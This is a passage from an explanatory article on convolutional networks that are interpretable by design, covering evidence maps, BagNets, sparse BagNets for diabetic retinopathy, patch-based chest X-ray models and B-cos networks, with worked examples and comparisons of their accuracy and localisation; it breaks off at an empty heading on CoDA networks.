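# Convolutional networks that are interpretable by design: tracing outputs to inputs and filters, and the cost in accuracy

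## What tracing a convolutional network's output means

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning system that classifies images or signals by passing them through layers of small pattern detectors learned from labelled examples. Medical image analysis and brain–computer interfaces use CNNs. A trained network computes a score for each possible class from a very large number of learned weights, but an ordinary network does not show which parts of the image raised the score or by how much.

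Some researchers leave the network unchanged and use a separate method to compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Others build networks that are interpretable by design. The structure of such a network yields the explanation, because the network computes its prediction from that explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models instead of black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Djoumessi and Berens (2026) write in *TTE-CAM* that networks interpretable by design give faithful explanations but often lose some predictive performance.

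### From an image to a class score

A filter is a small set of learned weights that a convolutional layer applies at every position of its input. For a 3 × 3 filter on a grey-scale image, the layer multiplies nine pixel values at each position by the filter's nine weights, adds up the products, and adds another learned number, the bias. The result tends to be large where the pixels match the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. The results over all positions form a grid called a feature map. The layer then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

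Each of a layer's many filters produces a feature map, and the filters of the next layer run over all of these maps at once. Each cell of a feature map is a unit, and the region of the input that can affect it is its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three. Most networks also shrink the maps between layers, which makes receptive fields grow much faster. Near the output of a deep network, a single unit's receptive field can cover the whole image.

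The same applies to signals such as electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. The input is a grid with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment, and filters can slide along time or combine electrodes. *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for EEG decoding and visualization* (2017) describes such a deep network, which learned to extract band power (the strength of the brain's rhythms within a frequency range) with particular distributions over the scalp.

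Near the end, many CNNs apply global average pooling, which replaces each of the last feature maps with its average. For each class, a linear layer then multiplies these averages by a set of weights and adds up the products, usually with a bias, to get the class's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Traces usually start from a class's logit because its probability also depends on the logits of all the other classes.

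Averaging and weighting are both linear, so their order makes no difference. One can first weight and add the feature maps position by position, which gives a grid with one score per image region, and average the grid afterwards. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this fact to draw what they called class activation maps. They set the last layer's bias to zero, with little or no effect on classification. A grid of this kind is an evidence map for the class, and its average is the logit. (Zhou and colleagues sum over positions where others average, which changes only the scale.)

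### Complete, faithful, understandable

A trace divides an output into contributions from particular inputs, filters or intermediate features. It is complete if the contributions add up exactly to the output, which anyone can check by arithmetic. Completeness is easy to achieve and does not by itself make a trace useful. For example, dividing a logit of 10 equally among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image gives a complete trace, but it provides no information about which pixels affected the logit.

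A faithful trace reflects how the network actually reached its output. Faithfulness is hard to check and easily confused with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for networks that process language in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the network would already understand the network and would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies what it explains and will therefore be wrong for some inputs.

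Networks that are interpretable by design also have to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that its makers must verify, with the same tests used for post-hoc methods. For example, researchers considered attention mechanisms, which weight the parts of a text, to be inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful.

A study of brain scans shows that heatmaps can become more plausible without becoming more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a standard CNN to distinguish three types of tumour, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They trained it once normally and once with a penalty for heatmaps that don't stay consistent when the image is transformed, for example flipped. With the penalty,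 the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 36% of images, up from 27%, so a radiologist might well prefer the new maps.

The same team then removed or restored parts of the image in order of their heat and recorded how the network's output changed. The new maps did better on one test (0.78 against 0.73 for the old maps) and worse on another (0.41 against 0.36, where lower is better), and the two tied at 0.57 on the third. Differences this small are weak evidence when they come from one dataset and one random seed, but the tests show no general gain in faithfulness to match the improvement in the maps' appearance.

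Even a faithful map might look bad here, because earlier work cited by Akter and colleagues found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. If a network relied on those parts, a faithful map would highlight them. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of such heatmaps, makes the converse point that a map can overlap the object and still be unfaithful if the network relied on the background.

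The third property is that a person can understand the trace. The other two do not guarantee it. A reader may learn nothing from a correct list of 50,176 pixel contributions. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) describes pixel-level maps of ordinary CNNs as looking like white noise.

### Why an ordinary network resists tracing

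For a given input, each ReLU in a network is either on, and passes its value through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Everything else in a basic CNN multiplies and adds, so the network applies the same linear function plus a constant to all inputs with the same on/off pattern. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) states as a theorem that the network divides the input space into regions, with one linear function and one constant in each. The output for any input x therefore equals W(x)x + b(x), where W(x) is the linear map for the region containing x and b(x) is the total contribution of the network's biases to the output.

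Two inputs and one hidden unit are enough to show the difficulty. Let

h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) and f = 3h − 1,

and take x = (1, 1). Inside the ReLU, 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, so the unit is on, h = 2 and f = 5. Multiplying out gives

f = 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 2.

The first input contributes 6 and the second −3, which makes 3. The other 2 comes from the biases and belongs to neither input. It is the hidden unit's bias of 1 multiplied by 3, minus the 1 at the end.

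The network contains no rule for dividing the 2 between the inputs. One could split it equally or in proportion to their size, and either would give a complete trace. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, instead assign the bias part to the locations of the biases, which in the example means 3 to the hidden unit and −1 to the output. They prove that the input part and the bias part always add up to the output of a ReLU network, and that without biases the input part equals the output. The trace is therefore complete, but when there are biases, some of the credit goes to filters rather than pixels.

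The bias part is substantial in real networks. Many CNNs use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map with averages from the training data. This adds implicit biases, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the explicit ones. The bias part b(x) also varies with the image, because the image determines which units are on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a test in which a network using only its bias term classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Guessing would give about 1%, since CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. A heatmap that leaves out b(x) can therefore leave out much of what the network uses.

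Even without biases, a complete trace can miss an input's effect on the output. With both biases removed, the example becomes f = 3 ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At x = (1, 3), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off and f = 0. The trace is complete, and it gives both inputs a contribution of zero. Yet the output is 0 because of the second input; with x₂ = 0, it would be 6. The linear map shows how the network transforms the input given which units are on, but not how the input determines which units are on.

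In a deep network every switch depends on many earlier ones. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, consider this a big obstacle to understanding, because the effect of one part of the image on a unit depends on the state of many other parts, and the unit's effect on later units depends on many others. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, add that the linear map summarises a ReLU network accurately, but people generally cannot make intuitive sense of it.

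### Explanations computed afterwards

Post-hoc methods explain a network that has already been trained. A gradient map shows how quickly the logit would change with a tiny change in each pixel. Grad-CAM works at a late convolutional layer. It weights each feature map by the average of the logit's gradient over that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along that line and multiplies the average by the pixel's change from the baseline. The resulting contributions add up to the output at the image minus the output at the baseline, so the method is complete relative to the baseline.

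All of these explanations can misrepresent the network, or at least not mean what a user takes them to mean. A gradient, for example, only measures how the output responds to small changes around the current input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so it gives x no credit for the output even though x is the only input.

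Integrated Gradients avoids this, but its result depends on the baseline. In the worked example with biases, a baseline of (0, 0) attributes −3 to the second input, and a baseline of (0, 3) attributes +3 to it. Both calculations are correct; they compare the same output with the outputs at different baselines. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that all of them rely on assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

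Grad-CAM's problem is its averaging. Draelos and Carin point out that using a single weight for a whole feature map removes differences between positions, even where the later layers treat those positions differently. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They trained a CNN with certain weights fixed at zero, so that its output could not depend on the bottom 24% of the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the right class was still among its five highest scores 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the block. They then made images with an animal in both the visible part and the blocked part. The blocked part held about 22% of the Grad-CAM map's strength, measured as a ratio of norms.

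HiResCAM, the replacement that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies gradients and feature maps position by position. It correctly highlighted nothing in the strip, but its maps were blank over 61% of the image, including areas that could affect the output.

Grad-CAM's fault does not arise in every network. Draelos and Carin show that if a CNN ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer gives the same map as HiResCAM and the class activation map, apart from scale. Djoumessi and Berens build this map into a trained network of this type by applying the final weights at each position before the averaging. The network then computes its predictions from the map, which is identical to the post-hoc one. This trace is exact only from the logit back to the last feature maps. Each cell of those maps may depend on most of the image, so, as Brendel and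 Bethge object, it is unclear how the heatmap relates to the pixels underneath.

### Design choices that make tracing easier

One remedy is to limit how much of the image can affect each unit. Brendel and Bethge's BagNets do this, so each score in the evidence map depends only on a small patch. The B-cos networks of Böhle and colleagues have no biases and push the weights to align with the inputs, so that W(x)x is the whole output and W(x) resembles the patterns that the network responds to. Other designers fix what the filters mean, for instance by tying each one to a class or a frequency range, so that a reader can name what each filter contributes. A network can also compare parts of its input with prototypes, which are learned reference patterns, and compute its scores from the similarities. If the task allows it, the designer can also make the network small enough for a person to inspect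 every weight.

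## Adding up evidence from image patches

### The evidence map in a standard network

Some ordinary CNNs need almost no change to yield an evidence map. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Write F_d(i) for the value of feature map d at position i, N for the number of positions, w_d for the weight that a class gives to map d, and b for the class's bias. The class's logit is

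logit = Σ_d w_d [(1/N) Σ_i F_d(i)] + b.

The two sums can change places. The average of N copies of b is b, so the bias can move inside the average as well:

logit = (1/N) Σ_i [Σ_d w_d F_d(i) + b].

The expression in the last brackets is the score of position i, and the scores of all positions form the evidence map. For example, take two feature maps with four positions each, (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), weights of 3 and −1, and a bias of 1. Pooling first gives averages of 1 and 1 and a logit of 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Weighting first gives the scores 13, −1, −1 and 1, which also average 3. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) derives the identity with the bias included, so the bias doesn't have to be set to zero, as Zhou and colleagues did.

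Djoumessi and Berens's TTE-CAM computes its predictions in this second order. It replaces the linear layer with one 1 × 1 filter per class, which reuses that layer's trained weights to combine the feature values at one position at a time. The team converted two trained ResNet-50s this way. One detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye, and the other detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Accuracy stayed at 89.9% for the first and 95.3% for the second, because the two orders are mathematically equivalent.

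The maps were no more precise than those from post-hoc methods. On the retinal photographs, 33% of the most strongly highlighted regions matched lesions that clinicians had marked, the same as with ordinary class activation maps. Two other post-hoc methods, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, reached 39%. On the X-rays, 12% of the map's activation fell inside the boxes that radiologists had drawn around the pneumonia, against 12–13% for the five post-hoc methods. Djoumessi and Berens's method has the advantage of producing a map with every prediction, without separate software, but they do not claim that it improves localisation.

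### How much of the image each cell depends on

The maps are imprecise because a single cell can depend on most of the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of the receptive field:

r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) · s_1 · s_2 ⋯ s_(l−1).

Here k_l is the width of the filters in layer l, and s_l is the layer's stride, the number of positions its filters move at each step. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters give 7 pixels if all have a stride of 1, but 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 if the first has a stride of 2.

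In ResNet-50, each cell of the last feature maps can depend on an area up to 483 pixels wide. The photographs in these medical studies are usually 512 pixels wide, which gives last feature maps of 16 × 16 cells. Each cell covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels when the map is laid over the photograph, but a cell near the middle can depend on almost 90% of the image's area. With the 224-pixel images common in ImageNet tests, every cell can depend on the whole image.

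In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that the influence of these pixels falls off from the centre in a bell-shaped curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has much influence. This helps to explain why class activation maps often look sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular score came from the pixels under its cell.

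In experiments on ImageNet, Karjauv read off the top class in every cell and compared the cells with boxes drawn around the objects. In EfficientNet, another standard CNN, at least one cell outside the box predicted the object's class in 55.3% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, this fell to 24.6%, so much of the apparent evidence in the background had come from the object itself. For ResNet-50 the fall was much smaller, from 34.5% to 28.7%, so most of its background evidence seems to have been real context, such as the water around a fish.

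### Retraining with a penalty on the map

Once the evidence map is part of the network, training can shape it. *Soft-CAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2025) used the same kind of head as TTE-CAM but retrained the network, optionally with a penalty added to the training loss. A lasso (L1) penalty adds up the absolute values of the scores in the map, which pushes weak scores to zero. A ridge penalty shrinks scores without removing them and suits diseases that cover a large area. Retraining also extends the method to VGG-16, an older CNN whose classifier has several layers.

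The interpretable networks lost little or no accuracy. Without the lasso penalty, the ResNet-50 version matched its black-box baseline on retinal photographs (89.9%) and on cross-sectional OCT scans of the retina (99.4%). It lost 1.1 points on chest X-rays (94.2% against 95.3%). The VGG-16 version matched its baseline or beat it by up to 0.8 points. Adding the penalty changed these accuracies by at most 0.6 points.

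The penalty helped more with localisation. On the OCT scans, Djoumessi and Berens checked how many of the 15 most highlighted patches overlapped drusen (deposits under the retina) that clinicians had marked. The share was 15% for Grad-CAM on the ordinary ResNet-50, 46% for SoftCAM and 86% for SoftCAM with the lasso penalty. On retinal photographs, the corresponding figures were 37%, 40% and 52%.

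A map that agrees better with clinicians is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Djoumessi and Berens also deleted the highlighted patches and measured how much of the network's confidence remained, where lower is better. On retinal photographs, the penalised ResNet-50 scored 0.78, while guided backpropagation, a post-hoc method that passes only positive gradients back through the network, scored 0.69 on the baseline. On OCT scans, the penalised network did better, with 0.57 against 0.80. These results are hard to interpret because the networks differ as well as the maps. The penalty also only makes the map sparser, and the receptive fields behind the remaining patch scores are as large as before.

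### BagNets

Shrinking the receptive field itself requires a different network. Brendel and Bethge built one in 2019 by replacing most of the 3 × 3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 filters, which don't enlarge the receptive field because k_l − 1 is zero. They also reduced some strides, which keeps the map fine-grained. These networks, called BagNets, have receptive fields of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on how many 3 × 3 filters remain.

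A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small patch, and a linear layer turns them into the patch's scores in the evidence maps. The name comes from older bag-of-features models, which count visual features in an image and ignore where they are.

For a BagNet with patches q pixels wide, the effects of separate changes to the image add up exactly. Let ℓ(x) be the logit for image x, and let δ₁, …, δₙ be changes to parts of the image that lie more than q pixels apart. Then

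ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + … + δₙ) = Σ_i [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)].

This holds because no patch contains more than one of the changes. If covering a dog's ear lowers the logit by 2 and covering its paw lowers it by 1, covering both lowers it by 3. In an ordinary CNN, the effect of covering the paw may depend on whether the ear is visible. Brendel and Bethge tested several ordinary CNNs. In VGG-16, they found few such interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart, but they found more in deeper and more accurate networks.

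Small patches carry a lot of information. On ImageNet, the right class was among the network's five highest scores for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel patches, the same as for AlexNet, the CNN that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. With 33-pixel patches, the figure was about 87.6%. PyTorch's documentation for *resnet50* lists 92.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with a simple recipe and 95.4% with a newer one. The simple recipe is the fairer comparison because Brendel and Bethge used PyTorch's default training script of the time. Compared with that ResNet-50, BagNets were 5.3 points less accurate with 33-pixel patches and 12.4 points less accurate with 17-pixel patches. They were also slower, processing 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their feature maps less.

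A BagNet cannot represent how parts are arranged. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle would. It cannot detect whether there is a frame between the wheels.

Its traces showed that the network recognised the tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The network also misclassified a picture of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches with the most evidence for the apple showed the green edges of cucumber pieces.

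Ordinary networks seem to rely on similar details to BagNets. When Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 small squares that a BagNet's map ranked highest, the average probability that a ResNet-50 gave its leading class fell to 0.29. Covering the squares ranked highest by the best of four post-hoc methods, which had full access to the ResNet-50, lowered it only to 0.38. This supports their view that local detail accounts for much of an ordinary network's performance on ImageNet, but it doesn't explain the 5-point gap.

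### The sparse BagNet for diabetic retinopathy

Early diabetic retinopathy appears as tiny bleeds and bulges in blood vessels, scattered over the retina. A network that adds up evidence from small patches should suit it. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, tried a BagNet with 33-pixel patches and found that its map was cluttered with positive and negative scores in healthy areas. They therefore added an L1 penalty to the loss:

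loss = cross-entropy + λ Σ |A_c(i)|,

where A_c(i) is the score of class c at position i, cross-entropy is the usual measure of classification error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On 15 annotated images, the share of positively scored patches that contained a lesion rose from 22% to 79%.

The team trained the BagNet with and without the penalty, which shows where the loss in accuracy came from. The task was to detect retinopathy of at least moderate severity. ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 94.2%, the BagNet without the penalty 93.6% and the sparse BagNet 92.8%. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.960, 0.957 and 0.937 respectively. Restricting the network to small patches lowered the AUC very little, and most of the drop came with the penalty. The differences are small and have no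 confidence intervals.

In a later, larger study, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse BagNet on 34,350 photographs to detect retinopathy of any severity, including mild cases that even specialists find difficult. They trained a ResNet-50 in the same way and compared the two models on 6,956 test images from the same source and, without retraining, on ten external datasets.

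| Test set | Images | Accuracy, sparse BagNet | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | AUC, sparse BagNet | AUC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (internal) | 6,956 | 90.6% | 91.4% | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| IDRiD | 512 | 89.1% | 88.2% | 0.879 | 0.864 |
| E-Ophtha | 434 | 90.3% | 93.3% | 0.944 | 0.972 |
| FGA-DR | 1,841 | 79.9% | 76.3% | 0.789 | 0.816 |
| DIARETDB1 | 89 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 0.931 | 0.811 |
| DDR | 12,513 | 82.5% | 88.7% | 0.926 | 0.963 |
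| DR2 | 445 | 87.9% | 87.6% | 0.922 | 0.866 |
| APTOS | 3,662 | 97.3% | 94.9% | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| FCM-UNA | 757 | 77.3% | 87.7% | 0.936 | 0.967 |
| Messidor-1 | 1,200 | 88.9% | 89.3% | 0.943 | 0.954 |
| Messidor-2 | 1,744 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 0.876 | 0.925 |

The paper calls the two networks comparable, which is fair for accuracy on the internal test set, where the 95% confidence intervals overlap. But 74% of those images are healthy, so a network that labeled every image healthy would already be 74% accurate. The confidence intervals for AUC do not overlap (0.894–0.913 for the sparse BagNet and 0.927–0.943 for ResNet-50). The sparse BagNet also detected fewer of the 1,838 images of diseased eyes (70.9% against 76.5%), missing about 100 more than ResNet-50. Lowering its threshold would catch more of them but raise more false alarms, and its lower AUC means that this tradeoff is generally worse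 than ResNet-50's.

Each network had the higher accuracy on five of the ten external datasets. The sparse BagNet's accuracy was 2.4 points higher on APTOS and 10.4 points lower on FCM-UNA, where the team blames poor image quality for the low scores. It was also 6.2 points lower on DDR, which contains more than half of all the external images. It is therefore too optimistic to conclude that the sparse BagNet loses no accuracy, even though the average difference over the ten datasets is only 0.6 points.

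The sparse BagNet's clear advantage was in finding lesions. Three ophthalmologists marked lesions on 65 test images, and the team drew boxes around the regions with the strongest evidence. A marked lesion appeared in 94.1% of the sparse BagNet's boxes (the paper's text also gives 96.0%), compared with 65.6% of the boxes from guided backpropagation on ResNet-50. On the five external datasets with marked lesions, the sparse BagNet's figure ranged from 65.6% to 96.5%, while the figure for guided backpropagation never exceeded 33.6%. Lesions that no box covers don't affect these figures. The team also had ophthalmologists grade images with and without the boxes.

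### When a local constraint suits a disease

Djoumessi and colleagues concluded in 2025 that interpretability need not reduce performance much if the disease fits the network's assumptions. A disease fits well when each sign is recognisable within one patch and more signs simply mean stronger evidence. Scattered small lesions meet both conditions, but more extensive abnormalities can too. *Clinically Interpretable Deep Learning via Sparse BagNets for Epiretinal Membrane* reports that a sparse BagNet performed on par with a comparable black-box model for a condition in which a thin membrane grows over the retina, probably because short stretches of the membrane are recognisable by themselves.

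The sparse BagNet is less reliable for severe retinopathy. When Djoumessi and colleagues trained their 2023 networks to assign one of five grades, overall accuracy was 85.0% for the sparse BagNet and 86.2% for ResNet-50. But the sparse BagNet never recognised grade 3, the second most severe, and graded 95% of those cases as moderate. Only 3% of all images were grade 3, so this barely affected overall accuracy. The team suspects that the lesions in severe cases are too large for the design. The BagNet without the sparsity penalty used the same 33-pixel patches and recognised 52% of the grade 3 cases, so patch size cannot be the whole reason. The penalty probably contributed by discouraging evidence spread over a wide area.

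Diseases defined by a combination of distant signs are harder still, because a sum over patches cannot express a diagnosis that depends on finding sign A together with sign B, rather than more of either. Suppose a patch with A adds a to the total evidence and a patch with B adds b. Two patches with A add 2a, two with B add 2b, and one of each adds a + b, which is halfway between. No choice of a and b makes the combination score higher than both of the other pairs.

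### Larger patches and added context

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to chest X-rays with larger patches. It cuts each 512 × 512 image into 64 separate squares of 64 × 64 pixels, runs the same EfficientNetV2-S (a standard CNN) on every square, and averages the logits. No information passes between squares before the averaging. Any existing network can replace EfficientNetV2-S.

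The team trained this network and an ordinary EfficientNetV2-S in the same way on 223,414 X-rays. The patch network's AUC averaged 0.907 over ten findings for which radiologists had outlined the affected regions, compared with 0.908 for the baseline. Over all 14 labels, the averages were 0.902 and 0.911, and the patch network's sensitivity was 3.5 points lower. Among the ten findings, the two networks differed most on pneumonia, where larger patches helped. Patches of 64, 128 and 256 pixels and the whole image all gave average AUCs between about 0.900 and 0.911, so a wider view added little for most of these findings.

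The most strongly highlighted point fell inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM on the baseline and 81.4% for a radiologist. Wienholt and colleagues warn that such figures do not measure faithfulness. A map can be informative without highlighting disease. When their network wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung in one patient, the map traced a chest tube, which is used to treat that condition.

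Like a BagNet, the patch network cannot account for combinations of findings in different patches. Wienholt and colleagues give the example of pulmonary congestion, which often involves an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. Several recent designs therefore let patches exchange information. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with attention layers, which pass information between distant regions, and still computes its prediction from class evidence maps. *SAP-ViT* (2026) divides the logits of a vision transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, into one contribution per patch.

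These networks regain the context that BagNets gave up. Their contributions still add up, but no longer belong to separate parts of the image, which is the guarantee that made BagNets traceable. In Karjauv's test, two transformer-based networks predicted the object's class somewhere in the background in about 90% of images. That fell to 36–38% when the object was covered. *SAP-ViT* accordingly describes its mapping of evidence back to the input as approximate.

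Even where that guarantee holds, the output can be traced only as far as a whole patch. A 33 × 33 patch of a colour photograph contains 3,267 numbers, which a deep network with the usual ReLUs and biases turns into a score. The map shows exactly how much the patch contributed, but a clinician has to look at the patch and guess which spot or edge was responsible.

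## Making the whole network one linear map for each input

A network that adds up evidence from patches does not show how the pixels within each patch contribute to the output. In *B-cos Networks*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) proposed a type of layer that allows the output to be traced to single pixels, however large the receptive fields are. The layer removes the two obstacles to tracing a ReLU network, which are the bias part b(x) and a linear map W(x) that people cannot interpret.

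### The B-cos layer

An ordinary unit without a bias computes w·x, the sum of its inputs multiplied by its weights, which equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w). Here ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the weight and input vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared values), and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the input is a positive multiple of the weights and 0 when the two are at right angles. For a given input, the output can therefore be large because the weights match the input or because the weights are large.

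A B-cos unit rules out the second possibility. It divides its weights by their norm, which gives weights ŵ with a norm of 1, and multiplies ŵ·x by a power of the cosine:

B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ·x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

The designer chooses the number B, usually 2. Since ŵ·x is ‖x‖ cos(x, ŵ), the size of the output is ‖x‖ |cos(x, ŵ)|^B. It cannot exceed the norm of the input, and it equals that norm only when the weights and the input lie along the same line. With B = 1, the unit is an ordinary linear one with normalised weights. A larger B weakens the response to inputs that are poorly aligned with the weights. At an angle of 60°, where the cosine is 0.5, the output is half of its maximum for B = 1, a quarter for B = 2 and about 18% for B = 2.5.

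The unit has no bias term, and it doesn't need a ReLU after it because any B above 1 already makes it non-linear. In a CNN, the layer applies each filter as usual, computes the norm of the patch under the filter, and uses the filter's output and this norm to get the cosine. The filter's weights ŵ are the same at every position, but the scaling factor |cos|^(B−1) varies by position.

### From layers to pixel contributions

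Once the input is known, each scaling factor is just a number. The unit's output is then a plain weighted sum of its inputs, with the weights |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) ŵ. Writing these weights for all units of the first layer as the rows of a matrix W₁(x) gives the layer's output, a₁ = W₁(x)x. The second layer does the same with a₁ as its input, so a₂ = W₂(a₁)a₁ = W₂(a₁)W₁(x)x. After L layers, the logits are

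W_L(a_(L−1)) ⋯ W₂(a₁) W₁(x) x = W(x)x.

Each class has a row in W(x) with one weight for each input value. Multiplying each weight by its input value gives that value's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the class's logit.

In an example with B = 2, the input x = (3, 4) has norm 5 and the first layer has two filters. The filter (1, 0) gives ŵ·x = 3 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The filter (0.6, 0.8) points in the same direction as the input, so its cosine is 1 and its output is 5, the largest possible for this input. The second layer receives a₁ = (1.8, 5), which has a norm of about 5.314. Its single unit has weights (0, 1), so ŵ·a₁ = 5, the cosine is 5/5.314 ≈ 0.9409, and the final output is about 4.70.

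Multiplying the scaled weight matrices traces the output to the inputs. The first layer's matrix has the rows 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). The second layer's matrix has the single row 0.9409 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.9409). Their product is W(x) = (0.5645, 0.7527). The first input contributes 0.5645 × 3 = 1.69 and the second 0.7527 × 4 = 3.01, which add up to 4.70.

In a real network, software gets the same result from one backward pass that treats the scaling factors as constants. But these factors also depend on the input, and the trace does not show how much each input affects them. In the example, the first filter appears to have no effect on the output because the second layer gives it a weight of 0. But if it had produced 0 instead of 1.8, the cosine in the second layer would have been 1, and the output would have risen from 4.70 to 5. An input's contribution can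 also differ from the amount the output would fall without that input. Setting the second input to zero lowers the output by 4.34, to 0.37, although its contribution is 3.01. ReLU networks have the same limitation, with on/off switches in place of the scaling factors.

### Why the weights come to resemble the object

Completeness follows from the algebra for any weights, but W(x) comes to resemble the object through training. In a plain B-cos network, each layer's output is bounded, so the whole network's output is too. The network can reach its bound only if the weights in every layer align with their inputs. Training for large logits therefore aligns the weights with the patterns that distinguish the classes.

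The loss function has to reward large logits. Böhle and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so it rewards a large positive logit for the right class and large negative logits for the others. The usual softmax loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it doesn't require any of them to be large.

The exponent B also affects what a unit's weights represent. In a two-dimensional toy problem in their 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues looked for the best weights for a single unit that had to separate one cluster of points from other points. They then moved the other points and left the cluster where it was. With B = 1, the best weights changed considerably because they describe the boundary between the two groups, but with a large B they pointed at the cluster both times. The weights of a unit with a large B therefore show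 what the class looks like, rather than how it differs from the rest of the dataset.

The team describes each pixel by six numbers, (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g, 1−b), instead of the standard three. In the standard format, a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so it can never contribute to a sum of weights times inputs, and the network would be biased towards bright areas. The six numbers always add up to 3, however dark the pixel is. They also give each colour its own direction, whereas in the standard format an almost black pixel such as (0.001, 0, 0) points the same way as pure red. The direction of the weights at a pixel therefore identifies a colour, and W(x) can be drawn as a colour picture. For a photograph of a bird, this picture shows parts of the bird.

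Deep networks also need normalisation layers, which usually reintroduce biases. Böhle and colleagues tested B-cos versions of a small ResNet that kept these biases. For some types of normalisation, including batch normalisation, the biases explained most of the difference between the two highest logits. They therefore remove the learned bias from these layers and, for batch normalisation, also stop subtracting the average stored from the training data. Subtracting an average computed from the current image adds no bias, because that average is itself a weighted sum of the input.

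Some networks instead learned to make a bias out of the image. In a B-cos ResNet-18, the edges of every image contributed strongly to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the object itself mainly lowered the scores of the wrong classes. The trace was complete and accurate, but a map that highlights the border of every image is of little use to a reader. The team solved this by changing the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1/1,000, the probability that the network assigns by default when it has no evidence. Pushing the scores of wrong classes far down then no longer reduced the training loss, and the positive contributions moved to the object.

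Completeness does not hold for vision transformers. Their attention layers fit the scheme, because attention computes a weighted sum of its inputs with weights that depend on those inputs. But transformers also add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. Part of the logit comes from these vectors, so the pixel contributions alone do not add up to the logit.

### CoDA networks, the forerunner

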